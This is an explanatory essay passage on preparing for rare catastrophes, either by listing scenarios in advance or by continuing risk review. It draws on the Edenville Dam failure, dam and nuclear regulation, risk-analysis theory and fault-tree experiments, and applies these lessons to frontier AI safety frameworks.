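# Pre-specified catastrophic scenarios and open-ended horizon scanning in the governance of advanced technologies

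## Two ways to prepare for rare catastrophes

Dams, nuclear plants, power grids and banks can all have very rare but catastrophic failures. Regulators prepare for these in two ways. They can describe particular catastrophes in advance, such as a flood of a stated size, and require a defence against each one. They can also continually review risks of all kinds, in the hope of noticing those that the specified scenarios leave out. Most regulators do both. The companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, and the lawmakers who oversee them, now face the same choice with much less experience.

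A dam failure in Michigan in 2020 shows how the two approaches work together, and how both can fall short.

### Edenville Dam

Edenville Dam, an earth embankment about 6,000 feet long built in the 1920s, held back Wixom Lake in central Michigan. A private company, Boyce Hydro, owned it when it failed. The dam's regulator for most of its last three decades was the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses non-federal hydroelectric dams in the United States. FERC required the dam to pass the "probable maximum flood" without water running over the top. The US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet *EP 1165-2-1* (1999) defines this as the flood to expect from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions reasonably possible in the river's basin.

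The probable maximum flood is a *listed scenario*, a harmful event that a rule, plan or policy describes in advance, with duties attached. A spillway large enough to carry that flood past the dam is a *standing mitigation*, a defence in place or ready before any sign that the event is coming.

Edenville never had such a spillway. The case study *Edenville Dam (Michigan, 2020)* estimates that the dam could pass only about 20 to 50 percent of the flood it was required to handle. An upgrade would have cost $5 million to $10 million, while Boyce Hydro's four dams on the river together brought in about $2 million a year. FERC revoked the licence in 2018, and a state regulator with a much weaker flood requirement took over oversight of the dam.

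On 19 May 2020, after heavy but not extreme rain, the lake behind Edenville Dam rose to between 1 and 1.5 feet below the crest. A section of the embankment 40 to 80 feet wide then gave way in seconds, although water had not run over the top. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* that the most plausible cause was static liquefaction, in which loose, saturated sand suddenly loses its strength without an earthquake. The released water destroyed Sanford Dam downstream, but nobody died. By then, about 10,000 people had orders to leave because the county's emergency manager, uneasy about the reports from the dam, had started the evacuation early.

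The dam failed without the listed flood ever coming, but this counts only partly against listing scenarios. France and colleagues trace one blind spot to the flood requirement. The engineers concentrated on the extreme flood in the regulations and did not study a range of lesser ones, so they missed the chance that moderate rain on frozen or saturated ground could push the lake to a record level. *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013), guidance from the US emergency management agency FEMA, had already warned that flood upgrades can give a "false sense of safety" if they leave likelier failures alone. But the forensic team also found that a spillway built for the extreme flood would have kept the lake lower in May 2020 and almost certainly prevented the failure, even though nobody had listed the mechanism that caused it.

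It would not have fixed the weak slope. Such weaknesses are meant to be found by *continuing review*, which is repeated assessment of risks beyond the listed scenarios. Edenville had some review of this kind. In 1993 FERC noted that such long embankments needed more test borings, but it did not make sure that anyone drilled them. In 2005 a team met to consider how the dam could fail, and old construction photographs showed that the builders had not compacted the sand, as previously believed. Still, nobody analysed the stability of the eastern embankment, where the break came. An ordinary analysis with accurate inputs would have shown that the slope was too weak, even if the analyst had never heard of static liquefaction, and the owners could have afforded to buttress it.

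*Horizon scanning* is the organised search, within continuing review, for early signs of new or neglected hazards. Here the signs were in a neighbouring field, the engineering of tailings dams, which hold mine waste. After several of those dams collapsed, their engineers paid growing attention to static liquefaction, but engineers of water dams did not typically consider it. France and colleagues recommend that water-dam engineers now consider it wherever a dam contains loose sand that is or could become saturated, and that they borrow methods from the tailings specialists. This advice is not binding. If a regulator made it a requirement, that would be *promotion*, which means moving a hazard from continuing review onto the list so that duties attach to it.

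### Whether an event has a name, and whether anyone must act

Whether a risk has been identified and whether anyone has a duty to act on it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. All four combinations occur. In the table, a duty to act means a duty to provide a defence or deal with a fault; a duty merely to study the event does not count.

| | Duty to act | No duty to act |
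|---|---|---|
| **Named in advance** | The probable maximum flood, at a federally licensed dam whose failure would endanger life | A nuclear accident that regulators consider too unlikely to design for fully |
| **Not named in advance** | An unexpected fault that inspectors find at a federally licensed dam | A hidden weakness at a dam whose regulator requires no comprehensive review |

The flood belongs in the top left because the current federal rule, FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022), requires independent consultants to evaluate a dam for floods up to the probable maximum if its failure would threaten life or cause significant property damage. The owner must respond to the corrective measures they recommend. Edenville shows that a legal duty does not guarantee protection. FERC spent years trying to compel the upgrade, but every available penalty would have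 cut the revenue the owner needed to pay for it.

In nuclear regulation, some accidents are named but need only be studied. A plant's design must withstand a set of "design-basis" events. *Beyond design-basis accidents*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a further class of accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts study these sequences to understand what the design can withstand, but the definition alone does not require anyone to build protections against them. Outsiders can easily mistake a named and extensively analysed accident for one the plant is protected against.

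The bottom left covers duties to act on events that nobody has described. FERC imposes such a duty by requiring a search and a response to whatever it finds. The consultants' report must state whether anything they observed suggests that an unidentified failure mode is active or developing. After they file it, the owner has 60 days to submit a plan and schedule, which FERC's regional engineer can approve or modify. Owners may propose to do nothing, but they must fully justify it. Conditions that call for emergency measures are reported to FERC without waiting for the plan.

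Most American dams get less than this. According to France and colleagues, states regulate over 90 percent of them, and most states still rely heavily on physical inspections and don't require a comprehensive review of design, construction and past analyses. Physical inspections can miss a great deal. The section of Edenville that failed had shown no significant seepage, which engineers normally take as a good sign. It had less protection than other parts of the dam, where the owners had added material to the slope because they could see seepage.

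### Where the line falls

FERC tells dam owners to search for unlisted failures as a supplement to the standard tests. When a system uses both methods, which one is better in general matters less than which events are listed, what obligations apply to listed and unlisted hazards, and how a hazard moves from one group to the other.

Regulators disagree about which scenario to prepare for, even for the same structure. FERC required the Edenville dam to be able to pass the full probable maximum flood, but the state regulator that later took over required it to pass only the flood from half the maximum rainfall.

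Some of the disagreement is about whether likelihood or harm should decide which scenarios to plan for. A very unlikely but very destructive event can be included under one approach and left out under another. The NRC's definition puts an accident beyond the design basis because it is unlikely. American dam regulators start from harm. In FEMA's classification, a dam has "high hazard potential" if its failure would probably kill someone, whatever condition the dam is in. British emergency planners use "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which are plausible but severe versions of each risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which the UK government commissioned in 2021, advised risk owners to give more weight to impact and preparedness and less to likelihood. It also recommended several scenarios for a risk, partly because a wider range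 reveals different capabilities that a response might need.

Preparing for catastrophes that are not on a list mainly requires a serious search for them. FERC's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2021) describe a method for this called potential failure mode analysis. A team that includes engineers and operating staff collects everything known about a dam, visits it, and proposes ways it could fail. For each proposed failure, the team writes out the whole sequence from the initiating event to the release of water or other harm, assuming that each step leads to the next. They consider likelihood only after the sequence is complete, because people otherwise tend to drop an idea halfway through when it sounds improbable. Then they list the facts that make the failure more or less likely, and discard candidates that are physically impossible, would do no significant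 harm, or are too unlikely to matter. They also check whether any failure is already under way.

FERC acknowledges that such an analysis is unlikely to be complete, because teams fail to imagine how components might interact and because a neat chain of events can lead them to overlook other ways a dam could fail. Inexperienced teams miss important cases. Finding no problems is therefore fairly weak evidence that a dam is safe, and the value of the result depends a lot on who took part. So the guidelines also call for general monitoring of the dam's condition, to catch problems that nobody has yet identified as a way it could fail.

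A hazard joins the list of pre-specified scenarios most quickly after a disaster. In February 2017, flows badly damaged the spillways at Oroville Dam in California. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then required focused assessments of similar spillways at other dams by the end of that year, according to its *Spillway Assessments and Inspections* (2017). Hazards can also gain attention without a catastrophe. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Draft Revised Cybersecurity Guidance for Hydropower Projects* (2026) describes an update that draws on new technology and on lessons from inspections and audits. Such guidance is weaker than a binding rule, but it changes which hazards dam owners are told to guard against.

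FERC reviews dams on a fixed schedule, with a comprehensive assessment every ten years and a narrower inspection midway between assessments. Dams already in the inspection programme have until the end of 2038 to complete the first assessment under the new rule. The Royal Academy of Engineering would rather set the interval according to how sensitive a risk is to technological and social change. A fixed date prevents owners from arguing their way out of a review. Ten years is probably tolerable for concrete and earth dams, but it would be far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

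### The terms in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Several of their developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from their models. These policies often contain *capability thresholds*, which are levels of AI ability that trigger specified safeguards. One example would be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A threshold differs slightly from a design flood because it describes what the system can do and leaves the catastrophe partly implied.

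*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. It adds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on the tools and software around them.

### What the evidence can show

Evidence about how to balance the two approaches comes from very different sources. Given assumptions about the hazards, theoretical models can show when a fixed defence is worth its cost and when flexibility is worth more. They cannot supply the probabilities of those hazards, which are the main point of dispute when catastrophes are rare.

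Experiments can test whether one search method finds more hazards than another, and random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the method. But the experimenter usually needs a list of known hazards to score the results against, and that list cannot include a hazard nobody has thought of. Follow-up studies, which compare earlier lists or forecasts with what later happened, deal with real hazards but seldom have a comparison group.

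The rules and records of older industries show which arrangements people can sustain for decades, but they are much weaker evidence that an arrangement prevented anything. For example, FERC's licensees have carried out more than a thousand potential failure mode analyses, but it is not possible to tell from that number how many dams would otherwise have failed.

Disaster inquiries give the most detail about how a hazard was missed, but they also need the most careful interpretation. France and colleagues call the Michigan dam failures "foreseeable and preventable", and they are very likely right about the weak slope. But the weakness is easier to see once people know which 1 percent of the embankment to look at. FERC's guidelines list this hindsight bias among the errors that dam engineers should watch for in themselves. Inquiries are also a biased sample, because forensic teams do not investigate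 dams where the same practices caught the fault in time.

Published AI policies show what developers have promised, new laws show what they must do, and a short record of incidents shows some of what their systems have done. This evidence is enough to find gaps in a list, but not to estimate how often a listed defence would work.

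## Theory: what a list of scenarios gains and what it costs

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The standard engineering definition of risk is itself a list. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The analyst answers all three for each scenario, and the risk is the whole set of answers:

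R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. Analysts still work this way. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites the 1981 paper for the practice of computing the probability and consequences of each failure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the same definition to AI.

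The usual way to get a single figure is to multiply each scenario's probability by its damage and add up the results, which gives the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick thought this loses too much information, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

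Both the sum and the curve cover only the scenarios that someone thought to include. A missing scenario has some probability and does some damage, so adding it can only push the sum and the curve up. The total over any list is therefore a lower bound on the risk, as long as the figures for the listed scenarios are right. (An analyst who exaggerates the listed dangers could still end up with too high a total.)

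Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government estimate of the risk from nuclear plants, argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite and no analysis could cover it, so careful work on the listed accidents could never reassure them about the others. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that every analysis is incomplete, but they did not think this was a reason to avoid building reactors, since any alternative would also have unlisted scenarios. This is a good reply when people understand the alternatives about equally well. It is weaker when one of them is a new technology, which probably has more scenarios that nobody has thought of.

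Their own solution was to add a category, "other", for everything nobody has thought of. Analysts would estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The evidence here is that no such event has happened yet, since any that had would already be on the list.

A clean record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose an industry has gone 100 years without a disaster outside its list of scenarios. If such disasters had a yearly chance of 1 in 100, the probability of a century without one would be 37 percent. At 1 in 1,000 it would be 90 percent, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 99 percent. The clean record is a reason to doubt the highest rate, but it hardly distinguishes between the two lower ones. It also does not indicate how bad an unlisted disaster would be, or what anyone should build to stop it.

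### A worked comparison

Even a complete list would not settle which scenarios are worth defending against. Kaplan and Garrick argued that people can judge whether a risk is acceptable only by considering it together with the costs and benefits of the available options.

A hypothetical event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. A standing mitigation costs $40 million a year and prevents 80 percent of that loss. Continuing review takes place with or without the mitigation. On its own, it has a 30 percent chance of detecting the event in time to prevent half the loss, so it prevents 15 percent on average. The example assumes that review prevents no further loss once the mitigation is in place.

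| $ million a year | Chance of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no defence | 100 | 10 |
| Loss avoided by review alone | 15 | 1.5 |
| Loss avoided with the mitigation | 80 | 8 |
| Extra loss avoided because of the mitigation | 65 | 6.5 |
| Cost of the mitigation | 40 | 40 |
| Net gain from the mitigation | 25 | −33.5 |

The mitigation pays comfortably in one column and loses a lot of money in the other, though only the probability has changed. The break-even chance, p, is the one at which the extra loss avoided equals the cost:

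p × $100 billion × (0.80 − 0.15) = $40 million

This gives a p of about 0.0006, or roughly 1 in 1,600.

Having a review makes the mitigation slightly harder to justify, since the break-even chance would be 1 in 2,000 with no review at all. If the review were good enough to notice the event 90 percent of the time, the mitigation would add only $35 million a year and would not be worth buying even at 1 in 1,000. People who oppose a standing mitigation because they expect to see the event coming are assuming that this percentage is high, and they should have some evidence for it. The assumption about overlap matters less. If review could still reduce any loss that remained after the mitigation, the mitigation would add $68 million instead of $65 million.

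The calculation treats a $100 billion loss as a thousand times as bad as a $100 million one, a shortcut Kaplan and Garrick warned against. A country that could not easily absorb the larger loss might reasonably pay for the mitigation even if the chance were well below 1 in 1,600. But a mitigation that passes the test may not be the best use of the money. Kaplan and Garrick point out that spending on car safety or drinking water might reduce risk by much more.

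Now suppose that one mitigation, still costing $40 million a year, works against ten separate events, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance and a cost of $100 billion. It adds $6.5 million for each event, or $65 million in total, so it is again worth its cost, although it would not be if it worked against only one of them. Seven such events would be enough to justify it. With ten, the mitigation would break even if it prevented only 55 percent of each loss.

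This is the case for general-purpose defences, such as backup power or the ability to evacuate people quickly. Planners who judge scenarios one at a time can reject a defence that is well worth having. A general defence may also help with events that nobody listed, as a full-sized spillway would have done at Edenville. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’* reports that the NRC task force that reviewed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident reasoned similarly. Because plants can face events more severe than their designers planned for, the task force called mitigation of such events an essential further layer of protection. It is difficult to show that a defence really works against all ten events, partly because people can easily think of extra benefits for a project they already want.

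### Arguments for listing

Nobody can build a larger spillway in the days between a forecast and a flood, and some defences are affordable only at particular moments. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, studied whether the Port of Los Angeles should harden a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise. The port would consider this only during a major upgrade, because hardening would cost far more at any other time, and the following upgrade might be decades away. If the port waited for clear warning signs, it would probably miss the upgrade. Naming the scenario in advance forces the port to decide while hardening is still affordable.

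The best reply is that an early defence may turn out to be the wrong one. Sriver and colleagues themselves concluded that the port might reasonably leave the terminal as it was. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early but keep their rules responsive to changing conditions. They could do both by first preparing the parts of a defence that take longest, such as legal powers and trained staff, and putting off the rest.

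Listing can also help when everyone already understands the danger. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always does what is best at the time can end up worse off than one that has to follow a rule. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain. But if people do build there, the government's best remaining choice is to protect them with dams and levees. Prospective residents can predict this, so they build, and the government then protects them.

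The government in this example chooses its flood policy after people have decided where to live, when it is too late to take into account how their expectations of that policy affected the decision. This problem arises even if the government is far-sighted and knows everything about floods. In Kydland and Prescott's model, choosing policy as one goes along gives the best result only if people's earlier choices do not depend on the later policy or do not affect welfare. Otherwise a binding rule, here a law against building on the flood plain, does better.

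Regulators of dangerous technologies can face the same problem. If an operator expects the regulator to relent once a plant is running and people depend on it, the operator has less reason to pay for defences at the start. A duty that applies before construction or product release spares the regulator the kind of bind FERC faced at Edenville.

A binding rule applies even when following it does harm. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a river that seldom floods but then sweeps away people's homes. Policymakers with discretion could help the victims, but a strict rule against bailouts would forbid it. A list of scenarios can likewise require spending on a danger that has turned out to be minor.

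A commitment also achieves little if the people who made it can easily change it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the AI developer Anthropic allows for weaker safeguards if another company passes a capability threshold without them. Such a clause is understandable, but it loosens the kind of commitment Kydland and Prescott had in mind. Their argument therefore supports lists in law much more strongly than lists in a company's own policy.

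Outsiders can check a specific duty more easily than a general one. An inspector can calculate whether a spillway will pass a stated flood, but will find it much harder to establish that a company has kept its risks under serious review. Mengesha proposes to bring this advantage to AI through a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in a standard format, so that others could compare them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had committed. A company that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. The aim is to discourage "cheap talk", meaning promises that are easy to make and unlikely to be kept.

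The registry is only a proposal, but Mengesha cites evidence from experimental games about climate change. When players were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. An agreed threshold might therefore be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. However, inspectors may check what is easy to check, whether or not it keeps anyone safe.

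### Arguments against listing

People can mistake a list for a complete account of the danger. The Center for Progressive Reform describes how communities build behind levees that can hold back a "100-year" storm because they believe no flood will come for a century. But such a storm has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, or about 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate how much an incomplete list leaves out. Touzet and colleagues found that published AI risk scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually omit part of the chain from hazard to harm.

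But a list can be used alongside a broader assessment of risk. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of likelihood across a wider range of risks. Publishing a list also lets critics identify what is missing, which is much harder when a company says only that it is watching for everything.

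Another complaint is that lists prepare people for the last disaster. US nuclear rules base design events partly on the worst natural phenomena recorded at a site and in its region. Lists that officials draw up after a disaster may also miss its causes. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that "lessons learned" reports are often written to prove that someone in authority has done something, and generally do not deal with the real causes.

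Planners would often have done better if they had prepared for the last disaster. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, planners of the New Orleans flood defences left some historic hurricanes out of their calculations because they considered them outliers. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010), the sociologist Lee Clarke notes that a well in the Gulf of Mexico had blown out in 1979 because of the same drilling problem as Deepwater Horizon, and that the same type of safety device had failed. Past disasters are a poor guide to events that have never happened, but they still belong on a list because people often neglect them.

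Rules can also encourage people to do the minimum. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of risk analysis and blamed much of it on a focus on compliance. Garrick said that analysts know how to do more complete assessments, but too many decision makers settle for what the regulations require, even though every plant has peculiarities that a general rule may miss. Risk&Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* raises a related concern about risk registers, the lists of hazards that many organisations keep. Staff may be so busy showing they are accountable that they manage the risks less well.

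None of this shows that operators would do more if the rules required less. Garrick's complaint could just as well be a reason to require more, including an open-ended search like the one FERC demands of dam owners.

A plan can also reassure people even if it is useless. Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) calls such plans "fantasy documents", an idea that came from research in Alaska after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Clarke found that the town of Valdez, at the end of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, and claimed it could respond successfully to a spill of 8.4 million gallons.

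The plans, which the government approved, were precise. Of every 4,000 barrels, skimmers would collect 1,000, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. Nearly all the rest would evaporate or disperse. The plans therefore implied a recovery rate of more than 60 percent. Clarke would count 20 percent as a success, and says that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered that much. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a cleanup can work, and applied them with little change to a huge spill.

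Guillén's (2001) review of Clarke's book describes electric utilities doing much the same thing when they based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for natural disasters. Clarke and Perrow, writing about the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York State, argue that organisations use unrealistic plans to justify increasingly complex systems, and that this helps explain why they learn so little.

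It is less clear that fantasy documents make disasters more likely. Guillén notes that Clarke sometimes suggests they have no effect and sometimes that they make organisations less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second view is right but wanted better support for it. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) suggests one way the harm could happen. A safety document can satisfy a contractual requirement and so allow work to start, whether or not it improves safety. That paper is theoretical, however, and Clarke's evidence consists of about a dozen cases, with no comparison group to show how common such plans are.

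Clarke also accepts that realistic planning has made some disasters less severe. The critique is best read as a reason to distrust untested plans. It has less force against a physical defence whose capacity engineers can measure. It also applies to continuing review, which can easily turn into a series of reassuring reports.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

The worked example depended on whether the event's probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but for very rare catastrophes, often nobody knows the probability that precisely. Sriver and colleagues call this "deep uncertainty", meaning that analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes.

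Robust decision making is a method that starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They identify the conditions under which it succeeds or fails, and only then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. They want a policy that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is not the best for any single forecast.

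Sriver and colleagues tested a proposal to harden a Port of Los Angeles terminal at its next upgrade, which would add 1 percent to the upgrade's cost. Across 500 combinations of uncertain factors, hardening paid for itself in 173. The clearest pattern among those cases was rapid sea-level rise, reaching about 2 metres by 2100, combined with larger storm surges and a terminal that stayed in use for more than 50 years. Hardening paid for itself in 109 of the 113 cases that fitted this description. For hardening to be worthwhile on average, the port's planners would have to believe that this combination had a probability of at least 7 percent.

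This is easier to judge than the exact probability of extreme sea-level rise. Two sets of projections put the chance of the sea-level condition at 14 to 16 percent. To reach 7 percent overall, the port would have to consider each of the other two conditions about 67 percent likely. That was hard to defend, because the port's terminals had never lasted so long and the increase in storm surges was at the high end of the scientific evidence. The port could therefore reasonably decide not to harden. A conventional analysis, with probability distributions for nearly all the factors, led to similar advice.

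The agreement is reassuring, but the new method did not change the decision in this case. Its main benefit is that people who disagree about the future can see what they would have to believe to justify the spending. The method still depends on some probability judgements, since the 7 percent figure comes from giving equal weight to the cases within each group. Sriver and colleagues say that the threshold would be higher if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the others. The method is also much better at handling scenarios of unknown probability than at finding missing ones, because it cannot test a policy against a process that nobody put in the model.

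Analysts who use robust decision making often compare options by their "regret", which is how far a choice falls short of the best choice for the same future. In the worked example, buying the mitigation when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 wastes $33.5 million a year. Going without it when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 forgoes a net gain of $25 million a year. Someone who wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would go without. But if a chance of 1 in 500 were also plausible, going without could forgo $90 million a year, and the same person would buy the mitigation. The choice then depends on the highest probability that people take seriously, and they can still disagree about that.

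Robust plans also often include steps that people take only if a warning sign appears. Mengesha argues that frontier AI policies need more of these steps, which the company would commit to in advance and take in response to warning signs from outside it. Existing policies have triggers for separate categories of danger, but Mengesha finds none for events that cut across them, such as a cyberattack that undermines biosafety in research laboratories. The trigger and the response go on the list, but most of the expense can wait until continuing review detects the sign. This can work only if the sign appears early enough for people to respond.

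## Experiments and follow-up studies on finding hazards

Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to add a category for "other" scenarios, so someone has to estimate its size. People tend to make this estimate much too small, even when they know the list of scenarios is incomplete.

### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed this with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The full version of their tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems".

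The first participants were college students. One group saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. For every 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, participants estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved the whole share of those branches to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages:

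| Share of starting failures (%) | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief missing (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine missing (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
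| Consistent figure for "all other problems" | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The last row shows the answers that would have been consistent with those of the students who saw the full tree. Those students gave 39 points to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When these branches were missing, only about 6 of the 39 points went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the branches still on the page. Deleting the three branches and scaling up the rest to fill the gap would put the battery at 43.2 percent and "all other problems" at 12.8. This is very close to what the students who saw the shortened tree wrote, so the warning seems to have made almost no difference.

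The third group did somewhat better, moving about 15 of 53 points, possibly because a dead battery is harder to forget than a faulty ignition switch.

In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that cars failed to start less often, from all causes together. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on a list, because a list with gaps already gives only a lower bound on the total risk, and its readers apparently lower their own estimates as well. They don't notice the gaps either. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that people judged a tree with half the causes missing to be about as complete as the full one.

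The researchers repeated the task with professional car mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and gave 6.0 percent to "all other problems". Sixteen saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave that category 21.5 percent, though 44.1 percent would have been consistent with the first group's answers. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people.

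This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics correctly reassigned about 41 percent of the missing share, compared with 16 percent for students given the same pruned tree. The groups were small, so some of the difference could be due to chance. But a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not fully allow for what was missing.

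### Why the missing branches disappear

The original explanation was availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a diagram brings only some examples to mind. Two rival explanations make the participants' judgments look more reasonable.

One explanation is ambiguity. Someone who sees no ignition branch may still think of a worn spark plug and file it under "engine", without having forgotten anything. The other is credibility. Readers normally assume, reasonably, that a diagram includes the main causes, but the experimenters had deliberately left some out.

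Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three. They varied how credible the cover story was and, separately, watched people think of causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity can make the problem worse. Clearer definitions would fix ambiguity, but availability is harder to deal with because someone has to find the missing causes.

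Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description H has some support, s(H), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of H against an alternative A is:

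P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

The important assumption is about "unpacking", which means replacing a general description with its parts. If H covers two separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂, then naming them usually increases the support:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

"Death in an accident" seems less likely than "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", although both cover the same deaths.

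Suppose four hazards each have a support of 10 when someone names them. A planner who sees all four gives each of them 25 percent. If two of them are instead grouped as "other", that category draws a support of only 8 because little comes to mind. The two named hazards then rise to 36 percent each, and "other" gets 29 percent, though it should still get 50 because the hazards are the same.

The same thing happens when a list divides one hazard more finely than the rest. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch of the fault tree seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. A risk register with six entries for cyberattacks and one for "new diseases" will probably make cyberattacks look like the bigger problem, whatever the true figures are. A simple check is to ask some people for the probability of the whole category and others for the probabilities of its parts. If the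 parts add up to much more than the whole, at least one set of answers is wrong.

Some of this could be an artefact of how the questions were posed. Lorenzo Strigini's review of the psychology for engineers, *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (1996), discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that people reason much better with counts than with probabilities. The objection has some merit, as *Support Theory* also reports a weaker effect for frequencies. But it does not account for the fault-tree result, because that question already asked about counts ("for every 100 times").

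### Named hazards can look too large

People tend to overestimate vivid hazards. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which researchers told students and members of the League of Women Voters that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the annual deaths from 40 other causes. Participants generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

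People's errors in estimating how many deaths each cause produces resembled the pattern of newspaper coverage. Two newspapers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates followed the newspapers' coverage closely even after the researchers controlled for the true death rates, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. Slovic and colleagues do not conclude that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors may also print what readers already care about.

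Opponents of listing catastrophic scenarios in advance can fairly argue that discussing an unlikely catastrophe makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of researchers working on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), who publicly raised some remote risks of their own work and soon regretted it because the scarier scenarios got the most publicity.

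But the fault-tree results suggest that silence also distorts judgment, because people give too little weight to a hazard nobody mentions, often by a large factor. The drawback of publicity applies as much to an open-ended review that publishes its worries as to a list. This drawback is mainly a reason to attach a rough probability to a listed scenario and to revisit it.

### Imagining that the failure has already happened

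If the problem is that causes do not come to mind, a technique for thinking of more of them should help. The best known is psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem". Before a project starts, the team imagines that the project has already failed badly, and each member writes down why.

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) supports the use of premortems with an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), *Back to the Future*. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Advocates of premortems often quote this figure.

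Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, and looked at how many reasons they gave and of what kind. They did not score the reasons against what later happened, so the 30 percent figure is at most a gain in the number of reasons, not in accuracy.

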